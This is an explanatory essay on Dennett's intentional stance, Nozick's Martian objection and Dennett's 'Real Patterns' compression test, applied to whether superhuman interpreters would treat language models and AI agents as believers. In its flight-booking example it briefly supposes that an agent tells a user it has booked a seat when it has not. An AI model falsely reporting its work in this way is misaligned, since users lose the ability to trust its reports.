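# Dennett's Martians and whether superhuman interpreters would see AI systems as believers

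## Three ways to predict a system, and what a superhuman interpreter would be

Large language models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then write new text. Users readily say that a model "believes" or "thinks" something, much as they would of a colleague. Suppose a mind could calculate everything such a program would ever write. Would it have any reason to say that the program believes things?

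Philosophers asked much the same question about people long before language models existed, and a lot of the vocabulary comes from Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) took a chess-playing computer as his example and described three strategies, which he called stances, that an opponent might use to predict its next move.

### Three stances toward a chess computer

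An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. This means following the input energy through every component until, in a 1971 machine, type strikes paper and prints the reply. Dennett called this "a pointless and herculean labor" but thought it would work in principle. Unless the machine contained a radioactive randomiser, quantum randomness would not prevent it, because digital circuits cancel tiny disturbances instead of adding them up. In practice people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns. For example, someone who knows no chess can predict that a flooded computer will not move its bishop.

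With the design stance, the opponent ignores the physics and relies on what the machine's makers built it to do. Someone who has the program can work through its instructions to find the move, and the prediction will be correct as long as each part does its job. Depending on the level of detail, those parts might be strategy generators and consequence testers, multipliers and dividers, or single transistors and switches.

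Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs had already become too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. An opponent's best hope was to treat the machine as a rational player, working out its goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and its information (where the pieces stand, perhaps also the opponent's weakness for trading knights for bishops), and then asking what the most rational move would be. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he thought it was a small step from "information" and "goals" to beliefs and desires. "Intentional" here is a philosopher's term for states that are about something, as a belief may be about a bishop, and does not mean "on purpose".

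Such forecasts fail when the opponent is wrong about the machine's goals or information, when no move stands out as best, or when the opponent plays worse than the machine and so cannot find its move. They are still useful. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that a typical position allows very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen have anything to be said for them, so considering only sensible moves rules out most of the possibilities. A strong player also predicts better from the intentional stance than a weak one. An interpreter far cleverer than us might therefore be better than we are at predicting both by physics and by reasons.

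A person can switch between stances toward the same computer, taking the intentional stance when playing against it, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it.

### When a system counts as a believer

In 1971 Dennett claimed little about whether the chess computer really believes anything. He defined an intentional system as any system whose behaviour someone can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he thought the predictions would be the same whether one called the ascribed states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". On his account, a system counts as intentional only from the standpoint of a person who is using some strategy to explain or predict what it does.

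Ten years later Dennett went much further, arguing that a true believer just is "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy", his new name for the intentional stance. An interpreter using this strategy credits the system with the beliefs it ought to have, which are mostly the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The interpreter also credits it with the desires it ought to have, beginning with survival, food and comfort, and assumes it is perfectly rational until the evidence requires a lower estimate. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because he correctly believes that a clever and honest friend told him so.

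The definition has to exclude some odd candidates, such as a lectern, which behaves exactly as a rational agent would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excluded it because attributing beliefs and desires to it gives us no predictive power that we lacked beforehand. We already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs to fit. A thermostat barely qualifies, with about half a dozen beliefs. Dennett saw no point between the thermostat and us at which real belief begins, only a huge difference of degree in how richly each is connected to its surroundings.

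The reason for excluding the lectern causes a problem when an observer can already predict everything. Such an observer gains no predictive power by ascribing beliefs to anyone, so by the same reasoning even a chess grandmaster would not count as a believer to that observer. The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection of this kind with imagined Martians who predict people by physics alone, and Dennett answered that the Martians would still miss a real pattern. Dennett also clarified his definition. Whether to adopt the stance is a free choice, he wrote, but how well it would succeed if someone adopted it is perfectly objective. He admitted that his earlier presentation had sometimes suggested that a thing can be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one, and he now rejected that view.

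Views of this kind are called interpretationism. Dennett himself used the word for one of two extremes, on which having a particular belief is like having style or talent, and whether someone has it depends on the interests of the person judging. At the other extreme, having a belief is like having a virus, which is a plain fact about what is inside someone. His own view combined elements of both. In the simpler definition now in use, given by Lederman and Mahowald (2024) in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has those states explains its behaviour well.

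"Well" means, very roughly, that the explanation is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and accurate enough over a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Gravity explains a falling apple at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts better across cases, so apples have no desires. A cell-biological explanation of why a woman buys coffee is far more complicated than "she wants coffee and believes this is the best way to get it", without enough extra accuracy to make up for it, so she does have desires.

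Other writers state the definition in terms of prediction. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a version in which the hypothesis that a system has rational beliefs and desires must predict its actions sufficiently well. The difference matters when the interpreter can already predict perfectly, because attributing beliefs to the system cannot then improve the forecast, though it could still give the simpler explanation.

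### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. What it has learned is stored in its weights, numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed in ordinary use. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports that the Pro version of its V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

In one forward pass the computer takes the text so far, puts it through a set sequence of arithmetic with the weights, and ends with a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. For the August 2026 release of V4 Pro that makes 129,280 scores, going by NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), the chip maker's page on the model. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If ℓ_i is the score of token i, its probability is

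p_i = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature piles the probability onto the top few tokens and a high one spreads it out. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 0 the program skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. It then adds the chosen token to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text, and so on until the reply is complete.

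The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. Among the models that *You don't need long context* (2026) covers, it ranges from 200,000 tokens for MiniMax M2.7 to as many as a million for GLM 5.2. Since the weights are the same in every conversation, any difference between conversations comes from the context or from random sampling. This leaves open what the believer would be. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the base model from an instance, which is the model together with a particular context, and they found that the degree of belief they inferred shifted as a model reasoned about a problem. An interpreter may therefore need to ascribe different beliefs to the same weights in different conversations.

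Anyone with the weights can do the same arithmetic on the same text and get the same probabilities, without any opinion about what the model knows or wants. DeepSeek publishes the V4 weights under a licence that lets anyone with enough hardware do this.

The copy is very good, but it can differ in small ways. For the 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. With no random draw, all the answers should have matched, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different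 sum, and the order depended on how many requests the server was handling at the time. When the researchers rewrote the code to keep the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

With the random draw switched on, a second party also needs the random numbers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, built a method on this for checking that companies run the model they advertise. Most software for running models samples by adding a random number g_i to each score and taking the highest total:

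token = argmax_i (ℓ_i + T · g_i)

All the g_i are determined by one number, the seed. Given the seed, the weights and the text, the checker reproduced more than 98% of the provider's tokens exactly, and numerical noise accounts for the mismatches. The checker computed each token from the provider's actual text up to that point. A copy generating its own text could diverge after the first mismatch.

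In Dennett's terms, running a copy is closer to the design stance than to the physical one, because the person doing it ignores voltages and follows the program. It is an unusual case, though, because nobody chose the weights one by one, and the person running the copy may not know what any of them is for. The weights fix the probabilities of the program's output for a given text, but in a long exchange some of the text comes from outside, such as the user's next message or a web page the program opens. Anyone forecasting the whole exchange has to predict those too.

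### Three kinds of superhuman interpreter

The most extreme is the Laplacean predictor, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It knows the exact physical state of everything and the laws of physics, and it has unlimited computation. Nozick's Martians are Laplacean predictors, so they can forecast the user and the web page along with the program. Predicting people this way has only ever been a thought experiment. But when a language model is given a particular text, a laboratory with the model's weights and random seed can already predict what comes next almost as well as a Laplacean predictor could.

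A bounded mind much better than ours still has limited computation. It can run copies of a model, as we can, but each run takes about as much computation as the original and gives an answer about only one text. A model with a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens has about 10^51 possible ten-token inputs, and no finite mind of any plausible size will run them all. To know how the model would respond to every one, it needs generalisations. Lederman and Mahowald defend belief talk about people on the grounds that it carries less information than a full physical description but is more efficient for high-level predictions and for circumstances that have not come about. That efficiency gives a bounded mind a good reason to consider using belief talk, but gives none to the Laplacean predictor, which has unlimited computation. A bounded mind might also find better generalisations than ours.

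Automated interpreters, tools that explain or predict the behaviour or inner states of another system, already exist. Smolin and Wilder built a simple one that doesn't use the weights of the model it interprets. It infers a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the model's answers about a case, such as whether a particular patient should be tested for kidney disease. They interpret this number as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, and the tool uses it to predict the model's other answers about the same patient. A tool like this can show whether ascribing beliefs gives good predictions, but not whether a machine would ascribe them on its own, because Smolin and Wilder built the belief variable into it.

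### Four questions in one

Whether a superhuman interpreter "would see AI systems as believers" is at least four questions, and they may have different answers.

1. Would it need belief talk to predict the system? A Laplacean predictor would not, by definition, and neither does anyone with the weights who only wants the next token's probabilities. For a bounded mind it depends on what other shortcuts there are. Dennett allowed that there may someday be other strategies for predicting behaviour, and said only that the intentional one is the one we all know now.

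2. Would it miss anything without belief talk? Perfect prediction does not settle this. Someone could forecast every move of a chess computer from its circuits and never notice that it was defending its queen. Has that person overlooked a fact about the machine, or only done without a convenient way of talking? Nozick's objection and Dennett's answer part ways here.

3. Would it in fact use belief talk? People use vocabularies that they could do without. Engineers can fully grasp a thermostat without saying that it wants anything, but with a complicated computer system or a space probe, as Dennett noticed, even the cleverest may find it practically impossible not to slip into talk of wanting and believing. An interpreter that learned from human writing might say "believes" out of habit, in which case its choice of words would be weak evidence of anything.

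4. Does its verdict decide whether the system has beliefs? If a thing is a believer only relative to some observer's strategy, then the verdict decides the matter for that observer and for nobody else. On Dennett's later view, how well the strategy would work is a fact whether or not anyone tries it, so even a superhuman interpreter could get the answer wrong or never look. Those who liken having a belief to having a virus would take the verdict as they take a good doctor's diagnosis: strong evidence of something that was already so before the doctor came in.

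## Dennett's answer: what the Martians would miss

### The objection from Mars

Engineers can deal with a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it. Nozick asked what would follow if some being understood us as well as engineers understand thermostats. Dennett reported this objection in *True Believers* and tried to answer it.

Suppose beings far more intelligent than us arrive from Mars, and they are Laplacean predictors. Where we see brokers, buildings and bids on Wall Street, they see swarms of subatomic particles. Their physics lets them know days in advance what ink marks will appear on the paper tape as the closing Dow Jones average, an index of American share prices. They never need the intentional stance, or even the design stance. Would we then be right to say that from their point of view we are not believers at all, any more than a thermostat is? If so, whether something is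 a believer is not an objective matter but depends on who is observing, and only observers who share our intellectual limits would see believers.

Dennett had an easy answer to scientists with ordinary powers. He imagined the US secretary of state announcing that he was a paid agent of the KGB, the Soviet security service. The event would be unprecedented, yet anyone could predict dozens of its consequences. The president would confer with the cabinet and relieve the secretary of his duties, reporters would write stories, editors would comment on them, and readers would send in letters. Dennett thought that no imaginable practical extension of physics or biology would let anyone predict this. People can predict it from the intentional stance because they ignore detail. They can't work out a trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words, but they may be very confident that the trader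 will not buy utilities today.

None of this helps against the Martians, because Nozick gave them all the calculating power they need. Dennett had to show that they would lose something other than convenience.

### Five hundred shares of General Motors

In his first reply, Dennett granted that the Martians could predict perfectly. They watch a stockbroker decide to order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials the telephone and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he gives the order.

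But he could have dialled with another finger or worded the order differently, and the market would have behaved the same way. Indefinitely many other patterns of movement, including movements by other people, would have had the same effect. Dennett wrote that Martians who do not see this have failed to see "a real pattern in the world they are observing".

Dennett compared the order for 500 shares to a spark plug. There are indefinitely many ways to make a spark plug, and understanding an internal combustion engine requires realising that different devices can fit the same socket and leave the engine running as before. He suggested that society has sockets too, and that all the ways of placing the order fit one of them and have just about the same effect.

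A spark plug has no beliefs, however, and the comparison shows only that physically different things can do the same job. Someone could see that many phone calls place the same order by knowing what a stock exchange is for, which is the design stance. Dennett brings in belief with a remark he added almost in passing. He wrote that society also has "pivot points," where what people do depends on whether they believe or want a certain thing, and not on any of the infinitely many other ways in which they are alike or different.

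Suppose one broker reads in a newspaper that General Motors is about to announce large profits, a second hears it from his brother-in-law, and a third works it out from the company's accounts. All three buy shares. The physical events that led to their purchases have almost nothing in common, but these three bought and their neighbours did not because they believed the profits were coming and wanted to make money. A Martian could calculate all three purchases, and even what each broker would have done had he dialled differently, without ever recognising that they share this explanation.

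The claim that needs most defence is that nothing except belief talk would group these different events together. Dennett held that the patterns are "describable from the intentional stance, and only from that stance", but he gave little argument for "only". Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* comes closer to giving one. He considered an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. He thought it not credible that a physiologist would find anything common to these episodes that was not also shared by behaviour unrelated to food. If that is right, "it was looking for food" picks out a group that physiology does not. The argument also gives a reason to treat thermostats differently, since a simple thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, and an engineer can describe all the closings by describing that mechanism.

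Maraguat (2010), in *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, put the first reply more bluntly, saying that the Martian predicts every movement of lips and every electron in the telephone line and the banks' computers, but does not really predict the purchase. Maraguat sided with Dennett against Nozick but called the argument half of a satisfactory answer. A reductionist could agree that the pattern is perfectly objective but say it is only a pattern in the behaviour of things that have no beliefs. Maraguat argued that, to block this objection, Dennett also needs to show that physical patterns are no more objective than other patterns.

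Maraguat thought that Dennett's own reasoning also applied to chemistry. Many different atomic processes would count as the same oxidation, so someone who followed only the atoms would miss the oxidation just as the Martian misses the purchase. If that makes purchases second-class, it makes oxidation second-class too. Maraguat acknowledged that, on this argument, chemical elements may look like useful posits along with beliefs, a conclusion Dennett was unwilling to accept.

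### Mrs Gardner's telephone call

In his second reply, Dennett describes a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling who watch the same scene. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and she answers, "Oh, hello dear. You're coming home early?" The rest of her side of the conversation shows that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine and to drive carefully.

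The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one holding a paper bag with a bottle of alcoholic fluid. Dennett called this prediction a little risky but a good bet.

The Martian makes the same prediction but needs vastly more information. He has to know, for instance, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles from the house, because otherwise it would hit another vehicle whose course he has laboriously calculated over hundreds of metres. As far as he can tell, the Earthling knows none of this. The Earthling's success would therefore look like magic to the Martian, who couldn't explain how the Earthling knew that the person who got out of the car to buy the bottle would get back in.

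Dennett opened the paper with Somerset Maugham's story of a servant who meets Death in the market at Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death already had an appointment with him that night. He thought the arrival of the wine would seem as inexplicable as that appointment to someone without the intentional stance. Dennett called fatalists "almost right". They are wrong that events will come out the same whatever anyone does, but some patterns in human affairs are strong enough to absorb physical disturbances. A red light or a closed wine shop would change millions of details in the Martian's calculation, but the Earthling's forecast would probably still come true.

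There is a flaw in the story, as Dennett admitted. The Martian is competing with the Earthling, so he already treats one human being as a creature with beliefs and with a desire to win. How could he then fail to see the others that way? Dennett's repair was to let the Earthling learn Martian, a language of modulated X-rays, and pass as a Martian. (He also argued that the Martians could not avoid treating themselves as believers, which is a separate argument.)

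A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford found another gap. If the Martian includes the Earthling in his calculation, the Earthling's forecast will not surprise him, because he will have predicted the exact X-rays that express it. Dennett agreed in a footnote, but replied that the words of the forecast would appear to the Martian one at a time, as on a Ouija board. The Martian would be baffled by how this "chunk of mechanism" could produce a true sentence about the car without access to the events the Martian needed to know about.

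With this footnote Dennett gave up any claim that the Martian predicts less. The Martian knows that the car will come and that the Earthling will say so, but he lacks an explanation of why the forecast and the car agree. Someone who thinks that deriving every event from physics explains everything will deny that he lacks anything, because he has derived both the forecast and the car, and their agreement follows. Someone who also wants to know why the forecast would still have come true if the traffic had been different will say that the derivations do not explain this, because each covers only the traffic there actually was. Dennett held the second view. The contest illustrates it vividly but would not persuade anyone who holds the first.

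Physicists who fully understand a system sometimes still talk about it as if it had wants and beliefs. In *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, beim Graben (2018) described an experiment at Argonne National Laboratory in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assembled into "snakes" that swam about and snatched up loose spheres, growing and speeding up as they did. One of the physicists, Igor Aranson, joked that the creature had a very bad temper, although he and his colleagues could explain its behavior with mechanics, electrodynamics and the equations of fluid flow. Beim Graben concluded that a cleverer observer can still use the intentional stance. This does not establish Dennett's stronger claim that Martians who did without the stance would be missing something.

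### An agent that books a flight

Both replies apply quite naturally to some AI systems, and an AI agent is a good test. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a web browser or an email account. The model can write commands, known as tool calls. The software carries out each command and adds the result to the text the model works on next.

Suppose Ana emails such an agent: "Please book me a flight from Boston to Chicago on Tuesday morning, for under $400." The agent could use the airline's own site or a travel agency's. It could sort the flights by price or by departure time, and fill in the date before the name or after it. If just twenty places in its confirmation email each allowed either of two phrases, the email would have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible versions. A different model could also have done the job, just as a different broker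 could have placed the order. Ana will have her seat in every case, because the airline's reservation system would accept any of these bookings.

An observer would be in the Martian's position if they calculated every token of one run but never noticed that the other runs would also have booked Ana's flight. The Thinking Machines experiment has a small real example, in which some answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and others as "New York City". The strings differ, but a reader who knows that Queens is part of the city would see no disagreement.

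Like the spark plug example, this does not yet involve belief. To bring belief in, suppose that Ana's meeting moves to Wednesday before the agent has booked anything. The agent might learn this from a second email, a changed calendar entry, or a message in French from her colleague. These texts need not share any words. A competent agent will book for Wednesday if it reads any of them, and for Tuesday if it reads none. An observer who says "it thinks the meeting is on Tuesday" when the agent has read none of them has grouped the cases correctly and can predict its mistake. This is the agent's version of what Dennett calls a pivot point.

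Suppose two observers compete to predict what will happen. One has read only Ana's email. She predicts that by evening there will be a reservation in Ana's name for a Tuesday morning flight from Boston to Chicago, that it will have cost less than $400, and that Ana will have received a message saying so. Her rival has the model's weights, the random seed and as many computers as he likes. He will easily beat her at predicting the next token. Predicting the reservation is harder for him, because he must also forecast every page the airline's computer sends back, while fares change and other customers take seats. To do that, he would have to be close to a Laplacean predictor.

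So the observer with the weights may do worse than the one with the email, whereas Dennett's Martian matched the Earthling. Her forecast from the email also survives disturbances that would ruin his. If the airline's site crashes, a capable agent will try again or go to another site, and she doesn't need to know about the crash. If he also knew the state of every server and of her brain, he could predict her forecast letter by letter before she wrote it. But he would then face Dennett's question about the Ouija board, which here is how someone who had read one sentence from Ana could write a true sentence about a transaction thousands of tokens later. The obvious explanation is that the agent has grasped what Ana wants and is trying to get it for her.

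In several respects, though, the agent is a weaker case than the Gardners. Nobody designed Mrs Gardner's husband to fetch wine, but the agent's makers built it to carry out requests like Ana's. An observer can therefore predict the booking from the design stance, much as anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at where it is set. The changed meeting is a better test than the plain request because "it does what the email asks" does not predict what the agent will do after a French message from a colleague or a stale calendar entry. An observer could add separate rules for calendars, colleagues and French, but would then need all of them to make the predictions that follow from "it thinks the meeting is on Tuesday".

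Reliability is another difference between people and AI agents. Dennett wrote that the claim that human behaviour has the intentional pattern is empirical, "but one that is confirmed beyond skepticism". He traced the success of the stance with people to evolution, which designed us to believe mostly what we ought to. An AI agent has only its training, and training on one sort of task may not make it reliable on another. It may book the wrong airport, or tell Ana that it has booked a seat when it hasn't. If such errors were common, the observer with the email would lose her advantage, and with it the argument that her rival was missing something. Experiments on particular systems are needed to find out how common they are.

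Bennett's condition is also harder to judge here. Every route to Ana's booking runs through the same weights, but so does every poem the model writes, which means the weights don't give bookings a unity that other outputs lack. Researchers can inspect every number inside the model as it works, which physiologists can't do with an animal. They might find one internal state that was present whenever the agent was going to book for Tuesday and absent otherwise. Then a description that never mentioned belief would pick out the right group, and the Martian could have the pattern without the intentional stance, though others would call that state the belief itself.

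The agent's contact with the world also matters. Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train just as well as a room's temperature, if someone attached it to different devices. Its "beliefs" are therefore hardly about heat. Such substitutions become harder as a system gains more ways of perceiving and acting, and a person would notice almost any of them. The flight agent has rich material about Boston, Chicago and air travel, but all of it arrives as text. If it were connected to an imitation airline site that returned plausible pages, it might go on booking seats on aircraft that do not exist. On this measure it falls somewhere between the thermostat and us, though it isn't obvious where.

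Lastly, an engineer could replace the model halfway through the job. The new model would read the email, the pages opened so far and the half-completed form, and carry on. If the observer's forecast still came true, what believed the meeting was on Tuesday? It could hardly be the weights, which changed, or what Smolin and Wilder call an instance, which includes the model. It may be the whole running system. This problem doesn't arise with the stockbroker, because a colleague who took over his call would have to be told what he was ordering.

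### What Dennett said about machines

Dennett wrote in 1971 that treating a chess computer as an intentional system implied nothing about what it is made of, where it came from, whether it is conscious or whether it belongs to the moral community. He added that one can always refuse to treat it that way "and accept its checkmates". He called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because it only plays chess, and left open whether anyone could expand such a machine into a faithful model of human reasoning.

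He did want "information" to mean something substantial. A sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses its information in one sense, but Dennett thought that sense too weak for the chess computer, which uses its information to choose a move. The distinction suits language models. How a model uses airline timetables when Ana writes would matter far more than whether its training text merely included them.

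In *True Believers*, ten years later, Dennett explained that a chess computer won't take your knight because it "knows" it would then lose its rook and does not want to. The example is in a list that also includes mammals, clams, thermostats, apple trees and lightning. Dennett acknowledged that the list mixed serious attributions of belief with useful metaphors and possibly outright frauds, but he thought it hopeless to sort the real believers from the things we merely treat as believers. The strategy works at least a little on all of them.

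In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. In *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), Dennett dismissed the claim that the machine was not really playing chess. He wrote that the best computer chess was almost indistinguishable from the best human chess, except that computers did not know when to accept a draw. They could not be bored or embarrassed, or worry about losing other players' respect. Deciding on a draw involves considerations outside the game, such as that life is short and some things matter more than chess.

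Some complained that Deep Blue merely searched through moves by brute force. Dennett replied that Kasparov's brain, so far as anyone knew, was also a massively parallel search engine with excellent methods for ignoring unpromising lines. He thought that saying Kasparov used "insight" only meant that Kasparov himself did not know how his good moves came to him. Dennett argued that nobody yet had evidence that the two played by fundamentally different means, but he did not claim that the match had settled any great metaphysical issue. This argument is separate from the one about the Martians, because it concerns what goes on inside the players, while the Martians' mistake was about a pattern in what people do.

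By 2023 machines could hold a conversation, and Dennett sounded alarmed. *The Atlantic* published his essay "The Problem with Counterfeit People" online on 16 May (Tufts University, *Publications*). In a passage that Crooked Timber's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023) quoted, he wrote that artificial intelligence now allowed anybody to make counterfeit people who could pass for real in many digital settings. He said we naturally treat anything that seems to talk sensibly with us as a person, which he called adopting the intentional stance. He described this inclination as "easy to invoke and almost impossible to resist, even for experts", and expected us all to be "sitting ducks".

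In 1981 Dennett had called adopting the stance a free decision, which is hard to square with "almost impossible to resist". But his test for belief always depended on how well people would predict if they adopted the stance, not on how readily they adopt it. By that test, a chatbot that charms everyone but behaves in ways none of them expected has a poor claim to be a believer. An agent that nobody wants to befriend might have a better one, if people could reliably predict its bookings by reasoning about what it knew and wanted.

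## When a pattern counts as real: the compression test

Dennett told Nozick that the Martians would miss a real pattern. The Martians could reply that belief is like the faces people see in clouds, a pattern that humans read into events because they are slow at physics. Ten years after that reply to Nozick, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offered a test for telling real patterns from imaginary ones. He took it from the mathematics of data compression, which applies to any data and does not depend on any notion of mind.

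### Nine hundred dots

Dennett printed six pictures, which he called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program drew every row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black squares side by side. Dennett named this pattern "bar code". The program also added random noise in varying amounts, so the squares are almost perfect in one frame and invisible in another.

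Suppose someone wants to send a frame to a friend who can't see it. They could go through the dots in order and say whether each is black or white, which takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits for any frame. Dennett called this list the bit map. They could also send "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white, with the following exceptions" and then list the dots that don't fit. If that message is shorter than 900 bits, there is a pattern in the frame.

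Identifying each wrong dot by its number would be wasteful. A number up to 900 takes about ten bits, so ninety exceptions would use up the whole 900. A good code does much better. If the noise flips each dot with probability p, the shortest code for the exceptions needs on average

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

The table adds 50 bits for stating the bar-code pattern itself, which is an assumption, since the exact figure depends on the language.

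| Dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions | Total with the pattern | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 123 | 777 |
| 10% | 422 | 472 | 428 |
| 25% | 730 | 780 | 120 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 | none |

The saving disappears at about 36% noise, when encoding the exceptions takes 850 bits. At 50%, each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and the frame shows no trace of the squares. Dennett denied that such a frame contains a hidden bar code, even though the same program produced it, because by his test the history of the data does not make a pattern real.

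A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so it can be real without anyone noticing it. Dennett imagined cutting one of the noisier frames into groups of four bits and writing each group as a single digit or letter. We could no longer see the squares, because groups of four do not line up with runs of ten, but the short description would still exist. Creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that we miss. So a superhuman interpreter could find real patterns in our behaviour that no human has noticed, and Martians who overlook belief could likewise be missing a real pattern.

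In a footnote, Dennett explains why a sender can't save bits by naming the frames A to F and transmitting a single letter. The naming system has to handle any possible frame, and there are 2^900 of them, so a name would also take 900 bits.

### A chess player made of squares

To get from dots to beliefs, Dennett used the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It has a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time moves in ticks. What happens to a cell at each tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off. This rule is the whole physics of the Life world, and every cell is visible, so anyone patient enough can predict everything in it exactly, as a Laplacean predictor would.

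Even here, people soon stop talking about cells. Five cells in a certain arrangement return to the same shape after four ticks, shifted one square diagonally, and enthusiasts call this a glider. An arrangement called an eater destroys gliders that hit it and then repairs itself. Someone who knows about gliders and eaters can predict a good deal without calculating individual cells, as long as no stray debris gets in the way.

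Mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer in Life from parts like these. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a version able to copy itself would need about 10^13 cells, which at a millimetre per cell would fill a screen three kilometres across. Such a computer could run a chess program and play against itself. An observer with no idea what it was would see a hazy glow. An observer who guessed that it was playing chess could, like a codebreaker, work out which streams of gliders stood for which moves. He could then predict the next stream by working out White's best move.

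Dennett compared this quick forecast with calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations, roughly 10^18 single-cell updates. The forecast may be wrong, because the program may play badly or debris may drift in and break the machine. But the example shows that talk of beliefs doesn't only cover for physics we don't know, since we know all the physics in Life and the chess is still there to be found.

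Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, pointed out that the Life world has a privileged bottom level, which real science may not have, and that observers can identify gliders in only one kind of data. Scientists trust an object more when it shows up in several independent ways. Physicists, for example, accepted atoms when quite different experiments gave the same count of them. These are good reasons to be careful about applying Life to physics, but a language model is unusually like Life, since anyone with the weights can inspect all of its arithmetic. Researchers can also compare a model's answers with the activity inside it, so they have two kinds of evidence instead of one.

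### The price of accuracy

Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a noisy frame. Jones bets on a plain bar code pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he gets only 5% wrong, though his calculations are much harder. Brown tells Jones that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his quick method lets him place more bets. Dennett saw no need to call either of them wrong. Engineers make the same choice as Jones when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

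The three stances differ in the same way. The physical stance gives more accurate predictions than the design stance, which gives more accurate predictions than the intentional stance, but greater accuracy brings "a loss of portability" and usually an unbearable amount of calculation. In Life, a cell-by-cell calculation for one chess machine is useless for another with a different layout, whereas "it will take the undefended queen" applies to both, and also to a human player like Kasparov. Dennett used this point against Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something better.

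Accepting noise has the awkward consequence that two successful interpreters can disagree about what someone believes. Suppose Jones and Brown each list the beliefs of a woman called Ella, and their lists agree in general but not point by point. Both predict her well over the years, and each attributes his errors to noise. They may disagree even about whether she will take her own life. Dennett held that there need be no deeper fact about whose list gives her real beliefs. If he was right, two superhuman interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same AI system and both pass the compression test.

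### What running time does to the test

The saving in the chess example was in calculation, but the 1991 definition counts only the length of the description. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it, however long the program takes to run. Ignoring calculation causes trouble when the observer is a Laplacean predictor.

If the chess machine runs for 300,000 generations, listing every cell at every generation takes 10^13 × 300,000 = 3 × 10^18 bits. The starting picture and Conway's rule give exactly the same information in about 10^13 bits, which is 300,000 times shorter. A Laplacean predictor therefore has a short, perfect description of everything the machine will do without mentioning chess.

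One response is to charge for time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that does this:

cost = length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it takes)

Levin's measure adds one bit each time the running time doubles. This penalises short programs that run a huge search. For example, a short program might search all 2^900 frames for one with some special property. If that took 2^900 steps, the program's total would exceed 900 bits, so it would be no better than the bit map. But simulating physics doesn't involve such a search. Updating 3 × 10^18 cells adds about 61 bits to a description that is already 10^13 bits long, so the time penalty hardly affects the Laplacean predictor.

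To reflect the computational burden Dennett calls "unbearable", the measure would need a much heavier penalty, such as one for every step of computation, or a deadline. A chess player who must reply within minutes can't use the simulation but can still ask what the best move is. The Laplacean predictor has no deadline. A heavier penalty would therefore favor the intentional description only for observers who face such limits, and nothing in the Life grid determines which observers do.

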